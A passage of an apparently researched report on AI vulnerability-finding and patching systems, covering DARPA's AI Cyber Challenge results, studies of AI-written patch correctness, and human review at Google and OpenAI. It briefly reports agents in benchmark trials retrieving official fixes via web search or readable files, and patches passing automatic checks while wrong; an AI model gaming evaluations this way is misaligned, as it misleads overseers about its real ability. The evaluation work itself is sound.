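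Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave its agents the most freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, started with a long list of possible bugs from language models and Infer, a tool that inspects code without running it. Agents discarded the unlikely candidates and tried to prove and patch the rest. To rank the candidates with little compute, the system used the probabilities that a model assigned to its own answers as a measure of confidence.

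The other four systems were just as varied. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, used AI to write over 90% of its code and ran 23 strategies. Shellphish built a system with 53 components. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models to support it. Lacrosse updated a system that was almost ten years old.

### Rules in place of approval

Because nobody could approve submissions, each team had to decide in advance what evidence its system would need before submitting. This was easy for proofs, because the system could run the input and see whether the program crashed. A duplicate proof did not count as inaccurate, but only the last proof of each flaw scored, so a late duplicate could lower the team's score. Every team therefore filtered out the duplicates it could recognise and submitted each new proof as soon as it had one.

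Even this simple rule could fail when a flaw didn't cause a crash on the first run. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once and discarded a valid proof when the program didn't crash, whereas a person who knew the code might have tried again.

Patches needed stricter rules because inaccurate patches counted against the team. Team Atlanta tested each patch against every proof it had and asked a language model whether the patch dealt with the root cause. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, Team Atlanta had built a way to patch flaws without a proof but switched it off before the final. Trail of Bits tested its own patches against up to 15 variants of a proof.

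Shellphish waited the longest before submitting patches, at least an hour. It ranked its candidates by how many proofs of vulnerability each one stopped, and fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for further crashes. All 11 of its counted patches were accurate, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects which flaws it patched. 42-b3yond-6ug chose its patches once an hour, looking for the smallest set that would stop all known crashes.

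The other three teams accepted more risk and tried to limit it. Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof. Fuzzing Brain had a language model review each speculative patch and then fuzzed the result for 25 seconds. Lacrosse used agreement between several models. All three also delayed speculative patches, which gave their systems more time to find a proof.

The four teams that insisted on a proof got 64 of 76 counted patches right, or 84%, while the three that did not require one got 35 of 126 right, or 28%. Speculative patches do not explain the whole gap, however. Most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated many patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly, Zhang and colleagues think. The rules treated redundant patches as inaccurate, so some of these bad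 patches may have been working fixes.

Those bursts lost Theori 16.3 points through the accuracy multiplier. Without any penalties, it would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220. It came third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Its two-to-one limit may not have helped much, because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately, and a ratio that looks safe across the whole contest can still allow very low accuracy on one challenge.

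Requiring a proof also has a drawback, seen most clearly in the assessment of bug reports, a task much like alert triage. The organisers sent out 13 reports in the style of an automatic code checker, of which eight were right and five were wrong. Trail of Bits endorsed a report only if it had a matching proof, so it answered just one, correctly. 42-b3yond-6ug mostly asked a language model, answered all 13 and got 10 right. In a security operations centre, an analyst could take the 12 reports that Trail of Bits left unanswered, but the contest allowed no human intervention.

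### When a system broke down

Reliability affected the final ranking more than skill at finding flaws did. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but their scores almost stopped rising after the third and fourth of the round's seven phases, probably because a Wireshark challenge's compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Almost all of Lacrosse's output for the round was more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

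Smaller faults also hurt teams' results. Because of a bug in its submission code, 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points and had only three accurate patches, though it had proved 41 flaws. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. Its own time limit for patching each flaw was 30 minutes, and in one Wireshark challenge the build used most of that.

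An engineer could have fixed several of these problems in minutes by clearing a disk or restarting a program. This made the contest a harsh test of L4, because a team that audits its system only afterwards learns of a full disk too late. Team Atlanta, whose system kept scoring through all seven phases, wrote that balancing innovation with stability "proved our greatest challenge".

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the contest depended on advanced techniques. In laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and a simple patching agent fixed 31. They concluded that a system that did only these two things, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. Language models did help considerably with the harder flaws. The contest systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, mostly in delta scans or where an input had to satisfy complicated conditions.

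### Two sets of success rates

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA has published two sets of percentages for this result. In August 2025, Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, gave 77% found and 61% patched in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, and CyberScoop and other outlets repeated these figures. The later version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% and 68%.

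Only the total changed. The organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and then corrected this to 63.

| | Of 70 flaws | Of 63 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found (54) | 77% | 86% |
| Patched (43) | 61% | 68% |

The second set is therefore correct. The 68% is the share of all the planted flaws that the systems patched, although DARPA's article describes it as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified". The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

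These are also combined results for seven systems. The most successful, Atlantis, proved 43 flaws. A project that ran only one of them should expect less than 86%.

The improvement since 2024 was still large. DARPA (2024) reported that the semifinal systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The average time to patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The challenges and scoring rules changed between the two rounds, so better systems may not explain all the progress. Models have improved again since the final, and Team Atlanta has tested 2026 coding agents on flaws from the contest.

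Zhang and colleagues found that patches could pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so a high score did not always mean a good patch, either.

### What the contest cost

The teams spent about $359,000 in the scored round, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per completed task, meaning a successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle. It contrasts this with bug bounties, in which companies pay hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a flaw.

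The $152 looks too low for that comparison. At that average, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 completed tasks, but the accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report imply only about 430 distinct correct submissions. DARPA probably counted duplicates, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, the average is about $830 per submission. In that average, a proof, a patch and the bundle linking them still count as three successes, whereas a bug bounty normally pays once per flaw.

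Neither figure includes the cost of development. Kim and colleagues report that each team also received $100,000 in computing and $150,000 in model credits to build its system, which doesn't count the teams' own time. Running costs matter more to a project that downloads a finished system. These came to hundreds of dollars per challenge, which a company could easily afford but a volunteer maintainer might not.

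### The flaws that nobody planted

The systems also found flaws that were already in the real software. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, and every team found at least one.

| Language | Real flaws found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 0 |
| Java | 12 | 11 |

The systemd maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws. Three of the 11 Java patches came without a proof, so a strict proof rule would probably have blocked them. This is the best argument for speculative patches, although the rule would also have blocked many bad patches.

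DARPA does not explain why the systems failed to patch any of the six real C flaws they found. It reports that they did about equally well in both languages on planted flaws. If they had the same 80% chance of patching each real C flaw, the chance of failing on all six would be less than one in 10,000. Something about these flaws or the circumstances in which the systems found them must have made patching harder.

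Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of which the systems had patched. By either count, the systems patched a smaller share of the real flaws they found than of the planted ones. There is no complete list of the flaws in real code, so no one can calculate what share the systems missed.

### Into real projects, with people back in charge

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish released their systems on the day of the results. DARPA scheduled the other three systems for release by 24 August 2025 and keeps all seven in a public archive. The archive also includes SHERPA, which writes harnesses automatically and so could take over some of the work people did for the contest. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

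The finalists' systems are much easier to download than to use. They were designed for large cloud clusters, while a small project needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. Projects also have to pay for language models and connect the system to their own way of building and testing software. OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project that grew out of the contest, is working on these problems and aims to give the systems a common interface so that developers can run several together. Zhang and colleagues write that open-source communities also need a defined workflow from AI-assisted discovery to the submission of a patch. A project would have to decide who approves what in that workflow.

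The organisers had people make that decision for the real flaws from the final. Kudu Dynamics worked with OSTIF and ADALogics, two organisations that help to secure open-source software, to contact the maintainers of each affected project privately. They shared the proofs and advice on how to fix the flaws, and kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. DARPA also held back the contest's data to keep those details secret.

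The return of the human gate is easiest to see by action.

| Action | Class | In the scored round | For the real flaws afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the code and test inputs | Read | L4 | Already done |
| Write a patch in a private copy | Write | L4 | Already done |
| Submit a proof or patch to the contest's server | Send | L4 | Not needed |
| Report a flaw to a maintainer | Send | Not part of the contest | L1, by people |
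| Merge a fix into the project | Write | Not part of the contest | The maintainer's decision |

Sending proofs of flaws appears at both L4 and L1 because the recipients differed. The contest's server could accept 1,200 proofs of the same flaw and discard all but one, but a volunteer maintainer would have had to read them. Anyone who intercepted a report to a maintainer could also have used the proof to attack systems that did not yet have a fix.

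## Tests of whether AI-written patches are correct

DARPA's contest scored patches with automatic checks, and some patches that passed every check were still wrong. Since then, several groups have measured how often this happens with newer models. A project that merged an AI's patches without review would rely only on such checks.

A patch is correct if it removes the flaw for every input, preserves what the program is supposed to do and adds no new flaw. Automatic checks usually confirm only that the patched program compiles, passes the project's existing tests and no longer fails on the one input the finder supplied.

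### How a wrong patch passes every check

Suppose a client can test its connection to a server by sending a word and stating the word's length. The server sends the word back, but it doesn't check the stated length. A request that sends "cat" and gives its length as 500 letters is a proof of vulnerability, because the server returns "cat" and the next 497 characters in its memory, which might include a password.

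An AI system then writes a patch that rejects any stated length above 100. A correct patch would compare the stated length with the actual length.

| Request | Unpatched server | Limit of 100 | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", stated length 3 | Works | Works | Works |
| "cat", stated length 500 | Leaks 497 characters | Refuses | Refuses |
| "cat", stated length 90 | Leaks 87 characters | Leaks 87 characters | Refuses |
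| A 150-letter message, stated length 150 | Works | Refuses | Works |

The limit of 100 letters passes every check because the project's tests contain only short, legitimate requests like the one in the first row, and the proof is the request in the second row. But an attacker can still ask for 90 letters and repeat the request until a reply contains something valuable. The limit also makes the server refuse long messages that it used to handle.

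Real software may crash far from the mistake that caused the crash. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Because of one wrong number, mruby's compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code expected an array, read the wrong memory and crashed. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the known exploit. But the compiler still produced bad code, so a similar operation elsewhere could still read the wrong memory, and some programs would now run with the wrong arguments without giving an error.

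### Team Atlanta's retest with newer agents

Zhang and colleagues' study of the contest provides the baseline for newer agents. In the study, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly patched 33 of the contest's 63 planted flaws (52%).

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports the same test with ten newer configurations, which combined four coding agents with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the versions date from February 2026. Each agent received the source code, the crash log and an input that crashed the program, and had up to three attempts. After each attempt, an automatic check compiled the program, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input. The agent saw any errors before it tried again.

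Team members then read all 630 patches and cross-checked 456. They classed a patch as semantically incorrect if it passed the automatic checks but did not properly fix the flaw, or if it changed the program's behaviour in unintended ways. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Configuration | Correct patches, of 63 | Correct share of those that passed the checks | Passed but wrong |
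|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 (52%) | 62% | About 20 |
| Weakest in 2026 | About 36 (57%) | About 60% | About 24 |
| Best in 2026 | About 45 (71%) | About 80% | About 11 |

Automatic checks alone would not have shown most of this progress. About 53 of the 2025 agent's patches passed the checks, compared with about 56 for the best agent in 2026, a gain of three. The reviewers found a gain of 12 correct patches, because far fewer of the newer patches passed the checks but were wrong.

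Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once because the manual review took so much work, so differences of two or three patches could be luck. The overall improvement is more convincing, since even the weakest of the ten configurations beat the baseline. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 made a clear difference, whereas running the same model in another company's agent usually changed the result by only a few patches.

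The reviewers found 145 semantically incorrect patches, for 34 of the 63 flaws. The most common fault, in 55 patches, was a change to normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly added a check for missing data but made the function exit early, which skipped the work that should have followed. Another 38 patches fixed a symptom rather than the cause, such as enlarging a buffer when the mistake was a miscalculated length. In 28, the new check was too weak. The reviewers disagreed about four patches, so even careful reading doesn't always settle whether a patch is correct.

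If a project had merged all of the best configuration's patches that passed the checks, about one in five would have been wrong. The project would also have marked the underlying flaws as fixed, so nobody would have had a reason to look at them again.

### Choosing among several agents' patches

Team Atlanta also tried having several agents patch the same flaw and another agent choose among their patches. The selecting agent, GitHub's Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex, received only patches that had passed the automatic checks, with no indication of which were correct.

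On flaws where at least one candidate patch was wrong, the selected patches were usually correct more often than the best single agent's, and never less often. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. Team Atlanta suggests that comparing patches helps because one that removes the cause of a flaw looks simpler than one that adds redundant checks around it.

This method can't help when every candidate is wrong, and agents often make the same mistake. When patching a Wireshark flaw, many relied on a packet length that the attacker controls. When patching a variant of a famous flaw in the Java library Log4j2, many allowed some kinds of remote lookup, although the correct fix was to disable the lookups entirely. A second opinion from a similar model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, and agreement between three agents doesn't justify merging a patch without review.

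### 1Password's six complex flaws

The password manager company 1Password published a much worse result in August 2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. The researchers chose flaws whose official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

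Each model tried to fix each flaw 540 times, with 20 attempts for every combination of three sets of working conditions and nine prompts. This produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the AI-written patches were clean fixes, which removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but also changed the program's behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

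More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, attackers could send text to a component that ran it as code. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the text, but an attacker may find another way to reach the component. The correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page reports that 17% of all patches were robust fixes. Underhill (2026), *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, quotes Hoodlet as describing the 17% as a share of the clean fixes alone. The 17% must be a share of all patches, since removing about a third from 26.0% leaves roughly 17%.

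The headline figures are averages over just six flaws, and 1Password says the results varied considerably between flaws. An average of 26% could mean that the models fixed each flaw about a quarter of the time, or that they nearly always fixed one, fixed another about half the time and never fixed the other four. Thousands of attempts make the result for each flaw more precise, but they provide little evidence of how the models would do on other flaws.

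### What wrong guidance does

Some of 1Password's prompts described the cause of the flaw or suggested a fix, and some of that guidance was deliberately wrong. This models a common situation, because the person who reports a flaw may understand the symptom but not the cause.

Underhill reports that the models fixed the flaw in 65.0% of attempts with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. They often followed a wrong instruction even when the results of running the program contradicted it. An automatic pipeline that passes outside reports straight to a patching agent would therefore work better if it left out doubtful diagnoses.

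1Password gives a smaller drop, from 31% to 15%. The 31% counts only clean fixes, whereas the 65.0% appears to include fixes that changed behaviour. Both accounts put the figure for wrong guidance at about 15%, so either nearly all the fixes made under wrong guidance were clean, or 1Password compared two different measures. The finding that wrong guidance is worse than none holds under either explanation.

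### The graders were the models under test

The strongest published criticism of the study is flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemical blog post. It objects that Claude and ChatGPT graded their own patches and each other's, so the grades would reflect the models' blind spots.

Mierczuk and colleagues had the model that wrote a patch grade it in a fresh session, and had the other model grade it too. They averaged the two models' grades in the published figures to balance the models' biases, and sent disagreements to people. Averaging does not correct a mistake that both models make, and people would not have been asked to review a grade on which the models agreed.

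According to flyingpenguin, the paper also reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own in only 65.9% of the cases they reviewed. There were five possible grades, so some mismatches may have been only one grade apart.

The graders tended to miss flaws, most clearly in patches for the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. They treated the official fix as the correct answer, but it contained a small mistake, which the kernel's maintainers repaired in the next change. The models reproduced the mistake in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24. If they had caught the other 224, the share of patches that added a flaw would have risen from 4.5% to about 8.2%, and the share of clean fixes would have fallen by at most 3.7 percentage points, to 22.3%. For the Chrome flaw, the graders also passed many patches that only moved the problem to another part of the code.

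These errors made the models look better than they were, so they don't support the view that the study was too harsh. Unknown errors may have had the opposite effect, because a grader that compares patches with an official fix can reject a sound alternative. The researchers recorded the known errors in their paper, which weakens flyingpenguin's charge of disinformation, although 1Password's blog post left them out.

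Trail of Bits made the opposite criticism of the study. Its review found that some prompts required the wrong fix or prohibited testing, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The study also used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

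Trail of Bits has an interest in the matter. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that FLAWED criticises, and was also the FLAWED authors' most recent former employer. Hussain, who used to work there too, faults FLAWED for ignoring earlier research. Still, 1Password has since conceded that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce.

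Together, the criticisms suggest that 26.0% is too high for the patches 1Password collected and too low as an estimate of what the same models could do with accurate reports and freedom to test. Even after both corrections, there is still reason not to merge patches for complex flaws without review, because about two in three were not clean fixes even with correct guidance.

### Why one study found 71% and the other 26%

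Model age can't explain the 45-point gap between the studies, because 1Password tested newer models than Team Atlanta did. Wrong guidance explains only a little of it, since 1Password's clean-fix rate rose by five points when the guidance was correct.

The choice of flaws probably matters most. Team Atlanta's set covers many projects and kinds of flaw and was not meant to be especially difficult, whereas 1Password chose flaws that needed changes in several places. Models tend to fix the route shown in the proof and miss a parallel route to the same flaw.

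Team Atlanta's agents also worked in better conditions: each had a working proof, an accurate crash log and three attempts with error messages in between. Team Atlanta's 71% comes from its best configuration, while 1Password's figure is an average over every prompt and working condition, including bad ones. People graded the patches in one study and models graded them in the other, although correcting the known grading errors would widen the gap between the two results.

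The difference also affects the reviewer's workload. At 26%, a reviewer reads almost four patches for each clean fix, compared with about 1.25 when 80% of the patches that reach the reviewer are correct. An attempt cost 1Password $2 to $3, so nearly all the expense is the reviewer's time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue, as Wheeler reports, that judging a complex patch can take as much understanding as writing one. If so, AI patches may save little time on the hardest flaws. They are more useful when the fix changes only a few neighbouring lines.

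### Later tests with stricter checks

Benchmark designers knew by 2025 that stopping one crash did not prove a patch correct. Meta (2025) added two more checks to its AutoPatchBench: one searched for new inputs that caused crashes, and the other compared the behaviour of the AI's patch with that of a verified fix. Three tests from 2026 show how much difference stricter checks make.

*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), the smallest of these tests, covers 20 flaws in Python projects and five models. The best model, GPT-5.5, fixed the flaw in 50% of its runs. The agents could not use a command line and had only 20 steps, so some did not finish. In JupyterHub, a system for shared programming notebooks, a smaller OpenAI model found the right file but tightened the wrong security exemption. Its patch passed every visible test but left the flaw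 in place. Five of the study's security checks had also rejected valid fixes, and correcting them raised the models' scores by three to seven points.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested AI patches for 112 past bugs from 84 projects by running the tests that each project's developers had added with the real fix. In one case, PHP's range() function, which produces a series of numbers, crashed when it received a number and an empty list. One plausible patch rejects arguments of different types, but PHP is supposed to accept some of these combinations, such as a number and text containing a number. The patch stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests but fails the developers' new test.

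| Model | Stopped the known crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. A project could therefore have a developer write a test of the intended behaviour before it considers any AI patch, instead of having the developer judge the patch afterwards.

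Le and colleagues also show how easily scores can be misleading. Telling the agent how to build and test the software raised the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches passing the new tests only from 28% to 36%. In separate trials, agents found the official fix through a web search, in the project's history or in a file that the testers had left readable. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) advises buyers to ask vendors whether their agents had internet access and whether the score covered anything beyond stopping the original crash.

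Models can also reproduce a fix from their training data. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches on an existing benchmark closely resembled the developers' patches. To build PatchBench, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They also chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, which makes their 213 tasks harder than average.

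The best of 11 agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the known crash in 97.2% of the tasks but solved only 59.2%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 56.8%. The contest's top three systems did worse even with new models. Atlantis solved 48.4%, Buttercup 42.7% and RoboDuck 29.6%. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to fixed workflows that were built to make up for weaker models and now restrict stronger ones. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task added only about two percentage points. 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

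The models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since these tests will probably score higher, as each new generation did in Le and colleagues' table. But the share of wrong patches among those that pass has to fall much further before a project can safely accept patches unread.

### How much better checks would help

The results for Codex show what each layer of checking contributes. The counts below are calculated from Shen and colleagues' figures. These include a manual review, which found that 7.1% of the patches that had passed every check still left part of the cause in place.

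| What a patch has to pass | Patches that pass | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| The known crashing input | 207 | About 90 (43%) |
| Also variants of that input, a search for new memory errors and the project's tests | 144 | About 27 (19%) |
| Also a comparison of its output with that of a correct patch | 126 | About 9 (7%) |

An ordinary project can run something close to the second set of checks, but not the third, which requires a correct patch for comparison. A project that still needs a fix doesn't have one. It could compare the patched program with the unpatched one, but that wouldn't show whether a difference is a mistake or a change the fix was supposed to make.

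The rule for closing alerts, which assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake, also applies to merging patches. If 19% of patches are wrong and a review costs $200, merging without review is cheaper only if a wrong patch costs less than about $1,050 on average. That might be true for an internal tool with few users, but it is unlikely for a mail server or an operating system.

Human reviewers also miss things, as the kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail shows, and none of these studies measured how often people get the same patches wrong. Waiting can also do harm. If attackers are already using the known exploit, a patch that blocks only that exploit may be worth merging at once, provided the project keeps the report open until someone finds the cause.

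## Human review of flaws found by Google's and OpenAI's systems

Google and OpenAI use AI to find and fix flaws in software that others maintain. Both have people check the AI's work before it leaves the company, partly because a patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong. By 2026, both also offered the same kind of system to customers, whose own developers check its work.

### Big Sleep's first flaw

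Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built an agent called Big Sleep. The first flaw it found in widely used software was in the database engine SQLite. According to Google Project Zero (2024), people chose the agent's starting points by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code and discarding the trivial ones. They then asked the agent to look for related flaws that each change had left unfixed. This method, called variant analysis, narrows the search because programmers often make the same mistake in more than one place.

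The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the rest of the search alone. It read the code, formed a theory and adapted a test that came with one of the changes. The test needed a module that this copy of SQLite lacked, so the agent looked for a built-in feature that would reach the same code and wrote a one-line query that crashed the program. SQLite uses the column number −1 as a code for a row's identifier, but one function treated it as an ordinary column number. In a release version, this mistake could have made the program write to memory just before the start of a list, which an attacker could probably have exploited.

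The agent finished with a summary of the crash that the researchers called "almost ready to report directly". They reported the flaw themselves in early October 2024, so reporting was at L1. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. The researchers also ran a conventional fuzzer, which did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. They still thought a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

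### Google's results since then

In July 2025 Google said that its Big Sleep agent had found a critical flaw known only to attackers, in time for researchers to report it before anyone exploited it. In August Google announced 20 more flaws, in programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the image tool ImageMagick. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the agent found and reproduced all 20 without human intervention. A human expert reviews the findings before the reports go out, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*.

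Google didn't say how many findings the expert rejected, so the error rate can't be calculated from the 20 flaws. No later public total for Big Sleep appears to exist, which makes it hard to tell whether its reviewers now handle dozens of findings a year or thousands.

The figures for 2026 come from a different Google system. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, built a chain of agents called the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes two human checks. One agent maps the codebase and marks the parts to skip, and a person reviews this map before the search begins. Other agents then find where outside input enters the program, propose possible flaws and check one another's conclusions. Finally, Mandiant's consultants try to reproduce every flaw the agents confirm and discard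 any they can't.

The early check takes little effort, and it can prevent mistakes that the later check would miss. If the map wrongly marks a folder as test code, no agent searches it, and the consultants see only what the agents found.

In ten months the system produced tens of thousands of findings, but only 12 CVEs, the identifiers that flaws receive in the main public catalogue. Another dozen flaws were still in disclosure. The low CVE count doesn't show how many findings were false, because some of the code belonged to companies, and flaws in private code rarely get a CVE. Agents have to discard weak candidates before people see them, since reviewing 10,000 findings at an hour each would keep five consultants busy for a year. In one investigation of stolen company code, Mandiant verified more than 100 high-severity flaws in two days, but it doesn't say how many findings its consultants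 rejected.

### How CodeMender writes and checks a patch

Google DeepMind's CodeMender takes a known flaw and tries to produce a patch. Popa and Flynn explain in *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) that it first looks for the root cause, using a debugger, a code browser and tools that trace how data moves through a program. In one case, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in an XML file, a common format for structured text.

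CodeMender then writes a patch and tests it. Besides ordinary tests, it can fuzz the patched program or use differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. A language model also compares the original and patched code to find unintended changes in behaviour. If a test or this comparison reveals a problem, CodeMender corrects the patch. Only patches that pass these checks go to a person.

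The same process applies to code with no known flaw. In the image library libwebp, CodeMender added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on memory access. Attackers had earlier used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking anything. Popa and Flynn write that the checks would have made that flaw impossible to exploit.

An AI judge can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the patch, as 1Password's graders did. In October 2025, Google's researchers still reviewed every CodeMender patch before submitting it to an open-source project. Projects had accepted 72 CodeMender patches over six months, about three a week, which was slow enough for people to read them all. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches Google submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

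### From Google's reviewers to the customer's

On 29 July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender tries to write a patch, and the service attaches it to the report. Enrolled projects receive these patches unless they opt out, but Google withholds them from projects whose rules restrict AI-written code. Google's engineers review the patches, which *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) calls a "temporary measure during this beta phase".

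If Google ends the review, sending a patch will move from L2 to L3, and a maintainer will be the first person to read it. OSS-Fuzz already sends bug reports automatically, but a maintainer can confirm a crash by running the input that causes it, while no single run can confirm that a patch is correct. The service tests whether the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functionality tests, but in PatchBench many wrong patches passed stricter checks than these. The share of patches that Google's engineers now reject would be the best evidence on whether Google can safely end the review, but it has not published any patch counts for the service.

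In the version of CodeMender for business customers, Google's staff are no longer part of the process. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, the agent proposes each patch on the developer's own machine. The patch enters the codebase only after one of the customer's developers reviews and approves it.

Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* promises customers that no Google engineer can read their code, so Google could hardly have kept its own researchers as reviewers. The customer's developer now approves each patch before it is submitted. Google's researchers had seen many CodeMender patches and knew how attackers get around weak fixes. A customer's developer may lack that experience and knowledge, but probably knows the program better and so is more likely to notice a change in its behaviour.

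This approval covers only the patch. To verify a flaw, CodeMender builds the customer's program and attacks it on a machine the customer controls. The local client can run those commands in a sandbox, but this is optional.

### Aardvark becomes Codex Security

OpenAI introduced its system as Aardvark in 2025 and renamed it Codex Security on 6 March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the system first reads a project's whole repository, which holds its code and history, and writes a threat model describing what the software has to protect and where attacks might come from. It then examines each new change to the code. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drafts a patch. A person reviews the result and can turn it into a pull request, a formal proposal to change the project's code.

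Aardvark found 92% of the known or planted flaws in test repositories. OpenAI did not publish the number of false alarms in the same test, which makes the 92% hard to interpret, because a tool that flagged every line of code would find every flaw.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the system scanned more than 1.2 million changes to customers' code in 30 days and raised 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI also reported that false-positive rates had fallen by more than 50%, but did not give the starting rate. If the rate fell from 80% to 40%, reviewers would face about 4,500 false alarms among those serious findings, but if it fell from 10% to 5%, they would face fewer than 600. In open-source projects, the system's findings had led to 14 CVEs, up from ten when OpenAI announced Aardvark.

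OpenAI's Codex had scanned more than 30 million changes in over 30,000 codebases by June 2026, according to *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026). Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The automatic count is weak evidence that the findings were right, because developers may have deleted or rewritten the code for other reasons. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings or say how many fixes used Codex's patches, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate.

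### OpenAI's rule for reports to outsiders

Customers review what Codex Security finds in their own code. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, its staff must decide whether the report is good enough to send. The company announced a policy for such reports on 9 June 2025. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no standard deadline for publication, because OpenAI expected AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to fix.

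Under the 9 August 2025 version of OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer must review the report of any flaw found by an automated system before OpenAI releases it. The engineer checks the report for accuracy, reproducibility and quality. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does this review. In effect, only one person has to examine a flaw found by AI, rather than two.

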